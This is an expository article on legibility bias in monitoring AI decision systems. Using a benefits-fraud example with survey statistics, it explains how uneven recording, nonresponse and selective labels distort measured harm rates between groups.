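# Legibility bias in monitoring the consequences of AI decisions

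## Monitoring deployed AI and the people it records poorly

Post-deployment monitoring means collecting and analysing evidence about how an AI system behaves, and what happens to people, once the system is in use. Monitors depend on records such as payment files, court registers, complaints, incident reports and usage logs. Some people affected by a system leave many records and others leave almost none, so most of the evidence about harm and benefit comes from people who are well recorded. Legibility bias is the resulting error in monitoring findings. The term has no settled technical meaning. Most of what researchers know about the problem comes from work on surveys, disease surveillance, record linkage and fairness audits.

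Suppose a benefits agency uses an AI tool to look for fraud and overpayment. The tool scores current claimants, and the agency stops the payments of those who score above a threshold. An AI decision is a choice about a person's treatment that depends on the system's output. Stopping a payment is an AI decision, even if an official clicks "confirm" on the tool's recommendation, and so is continuing a payment because the score was low. A consequence is whatever follows for the person. For example, a claimant who was never entitled to the money loses it, or a family that was entitled to it misses the rent and loses their flat. The affected population is everyone whose treatment the tool could change. This includes people whose payments continue and people the tool never scores, such as a claimant whose file exists only on paper or an eligible person who hears about the stoppages and decides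 not to apply.

### What monitors try to measure

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) describes what people who monitor these systems find difficult. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it in March 2026 as AI 800-4. Rao, Keller and colleagues worked at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) uses a newer name for the center, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The federal government now uses "super intelligence" where AI 800-4 uses "artificial intelligence", as Terrill (2026) describes in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*.

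The team began with 23 papers and a draft set of categories. In April and May 2025 it held three online workshops: one with 33 federal experts, one with 26 outside experts, and one with 157 participants, including model hosts, deployers, third-party evaluators and academics. The reading list grew to 87 papers. Reviewers then sorted the workshop comments and excerpts from the papers into six kinds of monitoring: functionality (whether the system still works as intended), operations (whether the service stays up), human factors (how people and the system interact), security, compliance, and large-scale impacts (system properties with wide downstream effects).

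Practitioners complained that they lacked ground truth for monitoring functionality, meaning verified right answers against which to check a system's outputs. Rao and colleagues cite earlier work that found such labels "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable" after deployment. For the benefits tool, the right answer is whether the claimant was entitled to the money, and the agency finds that out only when someone investigates. Downstream effects are even harder to monitor. Workshop participants asked how anyone would notice that certain groups suffer a disproportionate share of adverse events, and the question went unanswered. Rao and colleagues also report, from the literature on incident reporting, that a harm can spread over thousands of people and be unobservable in any one of them. User feedback doesn't solve these problems. One participant expected people to ignore pop-up surveys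 unless they were unhappy, and people can't use a reporting channel if they don't know it exists.

All this is testimony about obstacles, partly from notes of discussions, and it includes no estimate of how much harm any obstacle hides. Rao and colleagues also limited their scope to the AI system and the components that interact with it directly, leaving out societal indicators and wider economic trends. An eviction six weeks after a stopped payment is at or beyond the edge of that scope, and it is the kind of consequence that appears in some people's records and not in others'. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin about a workshop with more than 400 participants, still listed monitoring and evidence collection as future work.

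### Legibility

Officials had this difficulty long before they had software. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott described the premodern state as "partially blind" because its officials knew little about their subjects' wealth, landholdings, location or even identity. He called what they lacked legibility. States introduced permanent surnames, standard weights and measures, land surveys and population registers, each of which turned a complicated local practice into records that an official who had never visited the place could read and compare.

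*The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010), an essay in which Scott revisits the book's main ideas, gives a small example. People in Durham, Connecticut, call the road to Guilford the Guilford Road, while people in Guilford call it the Durham Road, and several neighbouring towns have a Durham Road of their own. Local people know which road is meant, but an ambulance dispatcher doesn't, so the road has a number, Route 77.

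Legibility developed unevenly. When Florence surveyed its territory in 1427, a third of households in the city declared a second name, compared with a fifth in the secondary towns and a tenth in the countryside. These proportions followed the presence of the Florentine administration almost perfectly.

Scott compares such records to abridged maps, which show only the part of a society that interests the official. The benefits agency's file, for example, records income, address and household size because entitlement depends on them, but not whether the claimant went without meals after the payment stopped. Scott argues that providing welfare requires legibility as much as political surveillance does, so he doesn't think such maps always serve hostile ends.

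Rinehart, in *Public Interest Comment for the National Telecommunications and Information Administration*, stretched the term from states to any metric, and pointed out that groups often stay illegible because they fall outside whatever process generates the data. For monitoring, legibility is how fully a person's situation appears in records that an institution or monitor can read. (The word has a separate use in AI safety, where *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems* applies it to problems that company leaders and policymakers can readily understand.)

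Detailed records can harm the people they describe. Tech Policy Press' *How algorithmic systems automate inequality* argues that welfare agencies train fraud models on past enforcement data, which over-represent low-income and minority people because the authorities watched them more closely. An agency can have extensive records of a claimant as a suspect but almost none of how its mistakes affected them. People have long understood that being recorded can harm them. Scott attributes the failure of the Florentine survey largely to foot-dragging and resistance by the inhabitants, who had little doubt about its purpose.

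### Older names for the parts

Eurostat's *Glossary:Coverage* (2021) defines undercoverage as the omission of units that belong to the target population, such as residents who die abroad and are left out of some countries' death statistics. The claimant with the paper file is missing from the tool's scores in the same way. Survey researchers distinguish undercoverage, in which the survey could never have selected the person, from nonresponse, in which it selected the person but got no data (*The Undercoverage–Nonresponse Tradeoff*). If the people who answer differ from those who don't, the result is nonresponse bias, the gap between the respondents' average and the whole population's.

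Epidemiologists make a similar distinction. *Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets* (Gibbons, Mangen and colleagues, 2014) uses "under-ascertainment" for infected people who never seek healthcare and "underreporting" for those who seek it but whose cases never reach the public health authority. A difference between groups in the chance of a report is usually called differential reporting. *Voices in the Loop* (2026), an atlas of participatory AI projects, warns of a related "documentation bias", in which projects with a disclosure mandate or communications staff are easier to find than equally important local ones that left only informal or non-English traces.

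Legibility bias covers these losses only when the recording probability, the chance that a harm enters the monitor's data once it has happened, differs between groups. If everyone who wrongly lost a payment had the same chance of appearing in the data, the total would be too low, but a comparison between groups would still hold.

### A biased model and a biased monitor

Evidence about an AI system can be biased whether or not the system itself is unfair. Suppose the benefits tool wrongly stops payments at the same rate in the city and in the countryside. City claimants live near a free advice centre and appeal, while rural claimants borrow from relatives and apply again later. The agency counts an error each time a tribunal overturns a stoppage, so the city has the higher recorded error rate, and an auditor who relies on these figures alone will report that the tool discriminates against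 city claimants. If the tool instead makes more mistakes about rural claimants, the same difference in appeals can hide or even reverse the gap, so an unfair tool can pass its audit.

Retraining the tool doesn't change who appeals, and better records don't correct a bad score. In practice, these faults are hard to tell apart because they often have the same source. If the agency trained the tool on old case files that contain little about rural households, and then checks it against new files from the same offices, both the tool and the check lack information about those households. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

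### From harm to evidence

A wrongly stopped payment has to get past several points before it counts as evidence of anything. In order:

1. **The tool scores the person.** A claimant whom the tool never scored has no AI decision on file, so nobody can connect what happened next to the tool.
2. **Someone observes the outcome.** The agency may check entitlement only where it stopped a payment. Outcomes that exist only for people who received a certain decision go by the name of selective labels.
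3. **Someone joins the records.** The eviction is in a court register and the stopped payment in the agency's database. A missed match leaves two records of one person unjoined; a false match joins the records of two different people.
4. **A group label exists.** This is recorded information on race, sex, disability or another characteristic by which an audit compares people. Without it the harm can count towards the total but not towards any comparison.
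5. **Someone reports.** The claimant has to suspect a mistake, know where to complain and think it worth the effort.
6. **An analyst looks.** Participants in the NIST workshops named the streetlight effect as a major challenge: the tendency to search where data is easy to get instead of where the answer is likely to be.

Moderate losses at each stage multiply into a large one. Gibbons and colleagues give an illustrative example for an infectious disease. Of all infected people, 90% have symptoms; 60% of those with symptoms attend healthcare; and 55% of those who attend are recorded in official notifications, so about 30% of infections are notified. Working backwards, 1,000 notified cases imply 1,800 people who attended, about 3,000 with symptoms and about 3,300 infections. *Estimating the Under-ascertainment of COVID-19 cases in Toronto, Ontario* applied the same method to a real epidemic,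 using a range of plausible values for each share instead of a single figure. For AI, *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes a comparable funnel into public incident databases, in which biases also multiply.

The arithmetic works only if each share is a share of the cases that got past the previous point, and if the cases all move along one route. Harms from an AI decision often don't follow a single route. A complaint can reveal an outcome that no file contains, and an analyst with joined records can find a pattern that nobody complained about. The six points are therefore more useful as a list of places to look for lost cases than as a formula.

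A single multiplier wouldn't work for everyone either. Gibbons and colleagues found that the right correction varies between countries and diseases, and often with age and sex. Multiplying all complaints to the benefits agency by the same factor might correct the total while leaving the comparison between groups as wrong as before. Gibbons and colleagues also note that migrants and marginalised people may be missing from both the population count and the case count. Leaving them out of both doesn't pull the measured harm rate down, so the rate looks ordinary even though it doesn't include them.

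### Three ways for data to be missing

Whether an analyst can correct for missing cases depends on why they are missing. Suppose the agency phones each person three months after stopping their payment and asks whether they have fallen behind on rent. Let H be the answer, let X be what the agency already knows about everyone (district, age, household size), and let R = 1 if the agency obtains the answer.

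Data are *missing completely at random* if the chance of obtaining an answer depends on neither H nor X, so that P(R = 1 | H, X) = P(R = 1). This happens, for example, if a disk failure wipes a random tenth of the answers. The remaining sample is smaller but still representative, so the agency loses only precision.

Data are *missing at random* if the chance that R = 1 depends on X but, once X is known, not on H: P(R = 1 | H, X) = P(R = 1 | X). Despite the name, the pattern may be far from random in the everyday sense. Suppose callers reach a smaller share of people in rural districts, but within each district, people who answer are behind on rent just as often as people who don't. The raw average then gives city residents too much weight. Because the agency knows everyone's district, it can correct the average by giving each rural answer more weight, as long as it has some answers from every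 district.

Data are *missing not at random* if the chance that they are missing still depends on H after the analyst has taken X into account. A claimant who fell behind on rent may also have stopped paying for the phone, and so can't be reached to report the harm. Among people of the same age in the same district, those who answer are doing better than those who don't, and weighting by age and district doesn't correct for that difference.

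The agency can't tell from the answers it has whether the rest are missing at random, because that depends on the answers it doesn't have. Any correction by weighting therefore relies on an assumption from outside the data. The agency can test that assumption by sending someone to visit a sample of the people who never picked up. Otherwise, it can compute worst-case bounds on the rate, the lowest by assuming that none of the missing claimants fell behind on rent and the highest by assuming that all of them did.

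## How uneven recording distorts a measured harm rate

Now suppose that the benefits tool really does make more mistakes about rural claimants. In one year it scores 8,000 people in the city (group A) and 2,000 in the countryside (group B). The agency wrongly stops the payments of 400 people in group A (5%) and 300 in group B (15%). As before, the agency's monitors learn of a wrongful stop only when a tribunal overturns it. City claimants live near the advice centre, and 60% of their wrongful stops reach the monitors' data, compared with 10% in the countryside.

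| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrongful stops | 400 | 300 | 700 |
| True rate | 5% | 15% | 7% |
| Recording probability | 60% | 10% | 39% |
| Recorded wrongful stops | 240 | 30 | 270 |
| Measured rate | 3.0% | 1.5% | 2.7% |

The monitors would report that the tool makes mistakes about city claimants twice as often as about rural claimants, when it actually makes them three times as often about rural claimants. They would also report an overall error rate of 2.7% instead of 7%, but anyone who knows that many people never appeal would expect that figure to be too low. The reversal between city and rural claimants is harder to suspect because nothing in the 270 files indicates it.

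Group A, the city claimants, accounts for 57% of the wrongful stops but 89% of the recorded cases. An analyst who reads the files to find out why the tool goes wrong will therefore see eight city cases for every rural one. The imbalance also distorts comparisons between repairs. A change to the tool that spares 150 rural claimants removes about 15 cases from the monitors' data, while a change that spares 30 city claimants removes about 18. The second change looks better when measured by recorded harm, even though it helps a fifth as many people.

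### The ratio rule

A group's measured rate is its true rate multiplied by its recording probability. Dividing one group's measured rate by the other's gives a simple rule:

measured ratio = true ratio × ratio of recording probabilities

For group B compared with group A, the true ratio is 15% / 5% = 3 and the ratio of recording probabilities is 10% / 60% = 1/6, so the measured ratio is 3 × 1/6 = 0.5. The sizes of the groups don't affect this result. The calculation assumes that every recorded case is real and that the agency knows how many people are in each group.

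The ordering reverses when the ratio of recording probabilities falls below one divided by the true ratio. Here that threshold is a third, so the monitors get the order wrong whenever fewer than 20% of rural cases reach them. At exactly 20%, both groups have a measured rate of 3.0%, and the tool would look even-handed in an audit. A smaller difference in recording is enough to hide a smaller disparity. If the tool made mistakes about rural claimants 1.2 times as often as about city claimants, recording probabilities of 50% for rural cases and 60% for city cases would hide the gap.

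If monitors record the same fraction of wrongful stops in each group, underrecording doesn't change the ratio between the groups' rates, but it shrinks the difference. Suppose the true rates are 5% for group A and 15% for group B, and 30% of wrongful stops in each group reach the monitors. The measured rates would be 1.5% and 4.5%. Group B's rate would still be three times group A's, but the gap would be 3 percentage points instead of 10. An agency that investigates only gaps of more than 5 points would take no action.

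A constant recording probability also cancels out when a group's measured rate is compared over time, so the proportional change is accurate. If group B's recording probability stays at 10% while its true rate rises from 15% to 18%, its measured rate rises from 1.5% to 1.8%, and both rates increase by a fifth. But suppose an advice worker starts visiting the villages, and the recording probability doubles to 20% in the same year that a better version of the tool cuts the true rate from 15% to 10%. The measured rate then rises from 1.5% to 2.0%, even though the true rate has fallen.

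The trend in the recorded total can also be wrong even when the probability of recording a harm stays constant within each group. Suppose a new version of the tool wrongly stops 300 people in group A instead of 400, and 450 in group B instead of 300. Total harm rises from 700 to 750, but the recorded total falls from 270 to 225 because harm has shifted to group B, whose cases rarely reach the monitors.

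### Asking everyone instead

The agency could survey all 10,000 claimants. Unlike a log of overturned decisions, which contains only people who suffered harm, a survey also collects answers from people with nothing to report. The measured harm rate is the share of respondents who report a wrongful stop, so it is distorted when harmed claimants are more or less likely to respond than the rest.

Let p be a person's probability of responding, and let y be 1 if the agency wrongly stopped their payment and 0 if it didn't. In a large population, the respondents' average of y will be close to mean(p × y) / mean(p), since each person counts in proportion to their chance of responding. Subtracting the true average, mean(y), gives the nonresponse bias:

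bias = [mean(p × y) − mean(p) × mean(y)] / mean(p) = Cov(p, y) / mean(p)

The covariance, Cov(p, y), is positive if people who suffered harm are more likely than others to respond, negative if they are less likely, and zero if they are equally likely.

Suppose half of group A and a tenth of group B respond, and that within each group people are equally likely to respond whether or not they suffered a wrongful stop. The agency gets 4,000 responses from group A, 200 of which report a wrongful stop, and 200 from group B, 30 of which do. The measured rate is therefore 230 out of 4,200, or 5.5%, compared with a true rate of 7.0%. The formula gives the same result. The mean response probability is 0.42 and the covariance is 0.023 − 0.42 × 0.07 = −0.0064, so the bias is −0.0064 / 0.42, or about −1.5 percentage points.

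The survey is accurate within each group, at 5% and 15%. Only the total is wrong, because group B makes up 20% of claimants but less than 5% of respondents, and weighting can correct that. But if harm kept rural claimants from responding, so that only 12 of the 200 rural respondents reported a wrongful stop, group B's measured rate would be 6%, and the weighted total would still be only 5.2%.

### What a low response rate proves

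The formula divides the covariance by the mean response probability, so a low response rate magnifies the effect of any covariance. If the covariance is zero, a low response rate causes no bias. If a tenth of each group had responded, the agency would have heard from only 1,000 people, 70 of them reporting a wrongful stop, and it would have measured exactly 7.0%.

A higher response rate can make the measured harm rate less accurate. If reminders raise the response rate in group A from 50% to 70% and have no effect in group B, the overall response rate rises from 42% to 58%, but the measured harm rate falls from 5.5% to 5.3%. This happens because the additional answers all come from group A, which was already overrepresented among respondents.

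According to a 2013 National Academies report, nonresponse would be a relatively simple problem if bias rose steadily with the nonresponse rate, because survey organisations could then reduce bias by working harder to get answers. Several reviews of real surveys found no such relationship. One of them, by Groves and Peytcheva in 2008, compiled 59 specialised studies and found very little correlation between the nonresponse rate and bias.

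The same survey can be biased on one question and accurate on another. Respondents whose answers give the agency too low a figure for wrongful stops would probably still give an accurate figure for the share of claimants born in the first half of the year, since birthdays don't affect who responds. A monitor therefore can't dismiss a survey because 10% of people answered it, or trust one because 60% did, without some idea of how responding relates to the harm in question.

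### Why more data doesn't cure selection

Official datasets often cover most of a population but are not random samples of it. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng began working on this problem when an agency asked him whether to trust a 5% survey sample or an administrative dataset covering 80% of the population. In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, Meng (2018) answers with an identity that separates a dataset's quality from its quantity.

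The identity starts from the nonresponse formula, with one change. In place of each person's probability of responding, it uses R, which is 1 if the dataset includes the person and 0 if it doesn't. The mean of R is f, the fraction of the population in the data, and the error is Cov(R, y) / f. A covariance equals the correlation between two quantities multiplied by both their standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). Substituting these gives:

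sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here ρ, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, is the correlation between being in the data and having the outcome. The middle term depends only on the fraction of the population in the data, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome in the population. The identity follows from algebra, so it holds however people got into the data, as long as the recorded values are correct.

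For the benefits survey, f is 0.42, σ is 0.255 and the error is −1.5 points, which makes ρ about −0.05. Most researchers would call a correlation that small negligible. Meng measures its effect by the effective sample size, which is the size of a simple random sample with full response that would have the same expected squared error. This size is at most about f / (1 − f) × 1/ρ², so the survey's 4,200 answers are about as accurate as roughly 280 answers from a simple random sample.

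If there were a thousand times as many claimants (10 million) and answers (4.2 million), in the same proportions, the error would still be −1.5 points and the effective sample size would still be about 280. This is because the number of answers enters the identity only through f, which would not change. The conventional margin of error, which assumes random sampling, would shrink from about ±0.7 points to about ±0.02. The agency would then publish 5.5% as a nearly exact figure when the true rate is 7.0%. Meng calls this the big data paradox.

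Covering a larger fraction of the population reduces the error only slowly. With the same correlation, the agency would need answers from about 74% of claimants to halve the error, which becomes trivial only when hardly anyone is missing. *Unrepresentative big surveys*, a 2021 blog discussion of the subject, accepts that a 99% sample would give almost no error even if its selection were somewhat biased, but warns against inferring that a dataset that is merely big comes close to that accuracy.

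Random sampling avoids the problem by keeping ρ close to zero. In a population of 10 million, the typical size of ρ is about 0.0003, whatever outcome is being measured, and it gets smaller as the population grows. When people select themselves, or an office's habits select them, ρ does not necessarily shrink as the population grows. The error is ρ × √(N − 1) times the standard error of a random sample of the same size, where N is the population. This is about 5 standard errors for the survey of 10,000 claimants and about 160 for the survey of 10 million.

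The agency can't calculate ρ from its survey alone, because R = 1 for everyone in the data and a correlation can't be calculated unless R varies. It also needs the true rate from another source. For election polls, the vote count later provides that rate. Using a large survey from before the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated ρ at about −0.005 for Trump voters. At that value, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would give an estimate about as accurate as 400 answers from a random sample.

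*The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) found the same pattern in the 2024 Cooperative Election Study, whose organisers chose 60,000 respondents to match the adult population on characteristics such as sex and race. The 4,222 respondents in Texas predicted Trump's share of the vote about as accurately as a random sample of 19 people would have, and the 88 in Wyoming about as accurately as a random sample of 17. These figures exaggerate the effect of selection because they include respondents who didn't vote. Among people with a confirmed vote, the average correlation between responding and voting for Trump was −0.0030 instead of −0.0044. By Meng's formula, that would roughly double the effective sample sizes, but Texas would still gain almost nothing from having 48 times as many respondents as Wyoming.

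Statistical reports often include an "effective sample size", but it doesn't show how uneven recording distorts a measured harm rate. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) explains that the usual version reflects the precision lost through unequal weights and leaves out any selection bias that remains after weighting.

### The US vaccine surveys

The COVID-19 vaccination campaign allowed an unusually good test of survey accuracy, because several surveys asked Americans whether they had had a first dose while the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the doses. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki, Flaxman et al., *Nature*, 2021) compared three of the surveys with the CDC's count. Delphi-Facebook, which Carnegie Mellon University ran with Facebook, invited a random sample of Facebook's active users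 every day and collected about 250,000 responses a week. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse collected about 75,000 per wave, and a more traditional poll by Axios and Ipsos collected about 1,000.

Of three surveys that estimated vaccination rates, the smallest, Axios-Ipsos, was the most accurate. By May 2021 its estimate was 4.2 percentage points too high, compared with 14 for Household Pulse and 17 for Delphi-Facebook. Delphi-Facebook estimated 70% when the CDC's figure was 53%, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox, Harvard researchers say* (2021).

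Bradley and colleagues put Delphi-Facebook's effective sample size at under 10. A random sample of n people has an expected squared error of about σ²/n, and with 53% vaccinated, σ² is 0.249. Setting 0.249/n equal to the square of Delphi-Facebook's 17-point error, 0.17², gives n of about 9. The same calculation gives about 13 for Household Pulse and 140 for Axios-Ipsos. The correlation behind Delphi-Facebook's error was only about 0.01. The paper acknowledges that the CDC's count also had errors, but they would have to be very large to explain a 17-point gap.

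A later study, *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, found a similar result in India. It compared two surveys against the government's vaccination records. The international version of the Facebook survey, with a median of 25,000 respondents, was off by 37 points on average, while a poll by the firm CVoter, with 2,700, was off by 14.

Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who helped run Delphi-Facebook, replied in *Big data, big problems* to an early draft of the US paper that had put the effective sample size at 20. They agreed that their survey overestimated vaccination, but argued that a constant bias does little harm to what they had designed it for, which was detecting changes and comparing places. They imagined two groups of equal size, one of which is half as likely as the other to get vaccinated and a quarter as likely to respond. The survey's estimate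 is then always 1.2 times the true rate, so it is 36% when 30% of people have had a dose and 72% when 60% have. The error doubles from 6 to 12 percentage points although nobody's willingness to respond has changed. The survey gets the direction of the trend right but exaggerates its pace, which fits Bradley and colleagues' finding that both large surveys showed vaccination rising too fast.

Reinhart and Tibshirani also reported that in most states the survey's figures followed the CDC's closely over time. This is weak support because the share of people who have ever had a dose can only rise, so almost any survey whose figures also rose would have matched well. Their evidence on ranking the states is stronger. On 27 March 2021, close to the survey's worst day by this measure, it ranked the states as accurately as a random sample of nearly 4,000 people would have. By summer, it was as accurate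 as a random sample of 15,000 to 20,000. A dataset can be nearly useless for estimating a national rate and still help identify the places with the lowest rates.

Under the ratio rule, a ranking of groups stays correct when their true rates differ by a larger factor than their recording rates. Once all adults could get a vaccine, true vaccination rates varied between states by enough to outweigh the differences in who responded. In the benefits example, true rates differ threefold between the groups and recording differs sixfold, so the ranking fails. A monitor who wants to compare groups using biased data needs evidence that recording varies less than harm does, however large the dataset is.

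Reinhart and Tibshirani also raise the possibility that some people answered falsely. Delphi-Facebook asked people directly whether they had received a vaccine. Axios-Ipsos asked whether they knew anyone who had, and listed "Yes, I have received the vaccine" alongside options for a family member or someone else. People embarrassed to be unvaccinated may have found the second question easier to answer truthfully. If so, part of the 17 points came from false answers rather than selection, and the correlation calculated from the total error mixes the two. A benefits survey would have the same weakness, because some claimants don't know whether the agency was entitled to stop their payments.

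### Worst-case bounds

Worst-case bounds need no assumption about the people who didn't respond. Of the 10,000 claimants, 230 reported a wrongful stop, 3,970 reported none, and 5,800 didn't respond. If none of the 5,800 suffered a wrongful stop, the true rate is 230 / 10,000, or 2.3%. If all of them did, it is (230 + 5,800) / 10,000, or 60.3%. If the answers are correct, the true rate lies between these two figures.

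The population's rate is the respondents' rate multiplied by the share who responded, plus the nonrespondents' rate multiplied by the share who didn't. The survey measures everything in that sum except the nonrespondents' rate, which could be anything from 0 to 1, so the gap between the upper and lower bounds on the population's rate equals the share who didn't respond, here 58%. A survey of 10 million claimants with the same response rate would have bounds just as wide.

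In *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, Dominitz and Manski (2024) applied this reasoning to a *New York Times*/Siena College poll in which about 1.4% of the people called responded. Among those who chose one of the two main candidates, the conventional estimate of Trump's support was 54.4%, plus or minus 2.5 points. Without any assumptions about the people who didn't respond, the estimate was 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points. They add that weighting alone can't narrow such a range.

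The lower bound of a range like this can be useful for monitoring harm even when the upper bound isn't, although survey researchers have long complained that such ranges are useless. *The Hidden 25 Percent*, an analysis of the 1980 General Social Survey, calculated that a nonresponse rate of 25% turns an estimate of 50% into a range from 37.5% to 62.5%, and found such ranges too wide to mean anything unless the nonresponse rate is very small. But if the agency had promised to keep wrongful stops below 2%, the survey's lower bound would prove that it had broken the promise, whatever the other 5,800 people might have reported. The tribunal records also provide a lower bound, of 2.7%, but their upper bound is 100%, because a claimant who never appealed may or may not have been wrongfully stopped. Only the survey's 3,970 reports of no harm bring the upper bound down.

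Partial knowledge about nonrespondents narrows the range further. For the poll, Dominitz and Manski showed that assuming Trump's support among nonrespondents was between 30% and 70% would cut the margin from 49.3 points to 19.7. If the benefits agency could justify assuming that between 5% and 15% of nonrespondents had suffered a wrongful stop, perhaps after visiting a sample of them, its range would shrink to between 5.2% and 11.0%.

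The same method can test a comparison between groups. With no assumptions about nonrespondents, the survey puts the harm rate between 2.5% and 52.5% for city claimants (group A) and between 1.5% and 91.5% for rural claimants (group B), so it can't establish which group fares worse. If we assume that the nonrespondents' rate in each group is within some fixed distance of the respondents' rate, then, leaving sampling error aside, the rural rate stays above the city rate as long as that distance is less than about 7 percentage points. Someone who doubts that the tool treats rural claimants worse would have to argue that the harm rate was over 7 points higher among city nonrespondents than among city respondents, or over 7 points lower among rural nonrespondents than among rural respondents, or both.

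## Outcomes that are never observed

When someone ignores a survey, the agency can still get their answer by sending an interviewer. Other gaps are harder to fill. A system may never score a person, a decision may prevent the outcome that would have shown whether it was right, or an outcome may happen without any institution recording it. Each gap distorts the evidence differently, and sometimes nobody can tell in which direction from the records alone.

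### People the system never scores

A model needs data when a developer trains it and again whenever it assesses a particular person. Most work on algorithmic bias concerns the training data. *Artificial intelligence and algorithmic exclusion* (Tucker, 2025), a policy proposal for the Hamilton Project at Brookings, concerns the data used in the assessment. Tucker, an economist at MIT, defines algorithmic exclusion as "failure or harm arising from insufficient input data". Similarly, a satellite navigation system with a perfect map can't give directions in a tunnel if it can't determine the car's position.

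In credit, the main example, a model that requires five years of formal income history produces no score for someone who has lived on informal or gig work. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a loan. The model scores 950 in group A and 600 in group B. In each group the lender approves 60% of the people with a score and nobody else. An auditor who examines the scores and the decisions based on them finds an approval rate of 60% in both groups. But 57% of all applicants in group A got a loan (570 people), compared with 36% in group B (360 people). The auditor can't find this difference in the model's outputs, because the model produced no output for the other 400 people in group B.

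Dividing by the number of applications instead of the number of scores would reveal the gap. Tucker argues that this is easy, since a program can log every case in which a required input is missing. Neither of the two US bills that the proposal examines, from 2023 and 2025, mentions such cases. But a log of failed requests would still omit people who don't apply because they expect a refusal.

Data scientists often fill gaps by imputation, estimating a missing value from data on similar people. That can work when one variable is missing, but an excluded person may have no row in the dataset. Tucker also reports that many real systems, including some at firms in or close to the credit-reporting business, don't impute missing values and return no prediction.

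Rent is a different case, although Tucker discusses it under the same heading. US credit scores have traditionally counted mortgage payments and ignored rent. In 2023 white households made up 64% of homeowners but 41% of renters, while Black households made up 8% of homeowners and 19% of renters. A tenant who has paid on time for ten years may well have a score, so an audit of scores would include them, but the auditor can't tell whether a low score reflects a risky borrower or too little credit history. One company charges tenants $5 a month to report their rent, and credit bureaus don't have to use the information. Tucker accepts that nobody knows how much more accurate the scores would become if they included rent, or how racial disparities would change.

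When a system gives out something people want, leaving out the people it never scored makes exclusion look smaller than it is. In the loan example, group B's approval rate appears to be 60% when it is 36%. The bias reverses when a system searches for suspects. Tucker limits the proposal to predictions that benefit the person. As a case where having no data may be better, Tucker mentions software that US immigration authorities use to find undocumented people.

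The benefits tool is closer to the immigration case. Suppose 2,000 claimants with paper files receive payments alongside the 10,000 whom the tool scores. The tool can't wrongly stop payments to claimants it doesn't score, so its 700 wrongful stops affect 7% of scored claimants but only 5.8% of all claimants. But if clerks hold back payments on paper files until they have time to check them, the unscored claimants are harmed in a way that the tool's log doesn't record. Whether 7% overstates or understates the rate of harm among all claimants then depends on how often this happens, which the agency can't learn from the scores.

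### Decisions that hide their own results

A judge who detains a defendant until trial never finds out whether the defendant would have come to court, and a lender who refuses an applicant never finds out whether they would have repaid. Lakkaraju and colleagues studied this problem of selective labels in 2017, using judges' past decisions to develop a rule for pretrial release. Kallus and Zhou (2018) explain in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* that the earlier work used differences between judges. Lenient judges release some defendants whom strict judges would detain, so their cases provide evidence about how such defendants behave. The comparison requires judges to receive similar mixes of cases, and it can't help with defendants whom every judge detains.

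Lenders had faced this problem earlier. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, describe two of their responses. In the "known good-bad" approach, an analyst trains and tests a model on approved applicants as if nobody else had applied. In "reject inference", the analyst also includes estimates of how the refused applicants would have behaved. More recently, D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that the data for evaluating a new decision system come from the system it is meant to improve, and welcomes new statistical methods for dealing with this.

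Selective labels hide some mistakes more than others. A lender's records show when a borrower defaults, but the refusal of someone who would have repaid looks like any other refusal. Similarly, a court records a released defendant's failure to appear, but cannot record that a detained defendant would have appeared. The institution therefore has evidence of the mistakes that harm it, but almost none of the mistakes that harm the people it refuses or detains.

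### Fairness corrections that inherit the old decisions

A lender that wants to treat two groups equally might adjust its model to approve the same share of creditworthy people in each, which researchers call equal opportunity. The lender can do this by setting a separate score threshold for each group, but it knows who was creditworthy only among people who got a loan. Kallus and Zhou use the term residual unfairness for the inequality that remains when the lender applies those thresholds to everyone.

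Suppose the lender chooses thresholds that approve 80% of creditworthy past borrowers in each group. Among all creditworthy applicants, the same thresholds approve 70% in group A and 50% in group B. Moving from past borrowers to all applicants changes the rate by −10 points in group A and −30 in group B, and the residual unfairness is the difference between the two changes:

residual unfairness = (70 − 80) − (50 − 80) = 20 percentage points

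The drop can be larger in group B if earlier loan officers demanded more of its members. In that case, those who got loans had unusually good scores, so a threshold that suits them is too high for other creditworthy people in the group. Kallus and Zhou prove that if past screening changed the distribution of scores in certain ways, the correction continues to disadvantage the same group as the old decisions did. In their simulation of 100,000 loan applicants, the corrected policy was always harsher on that group than a policy derived from the full data. They report the same pattern for New York's stop-and-frisk policing.

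When those conditions hold, an auditor who checks the model on past borrowers will report no gap even though one exists. The conditions concern scores in the whole population, so the auditor needs data on people outside the approved group to check them. Correcting the measure also requires such data, but it doesn't always require the refused applicants' outcomes, because reweighting the borrowers to resemble all applicants can be enough.

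### What accepted people can reveal about disparity

One common measure of fairness compares groups' approval rates among people who would repay a loan. A 2026 paper shows that this measure is useless when an auditor calculates it from accepted people alone. Suppose 600 applicants in each of two groups would repay, and the lender approves 480 of them in group A (80%) and 240 in group B (40%), a gap of 40 points. The lender's repayment records contain only people it approved, so the approval rate in those records is 100% for both groups, and the gap is zero whatever the lender decided.

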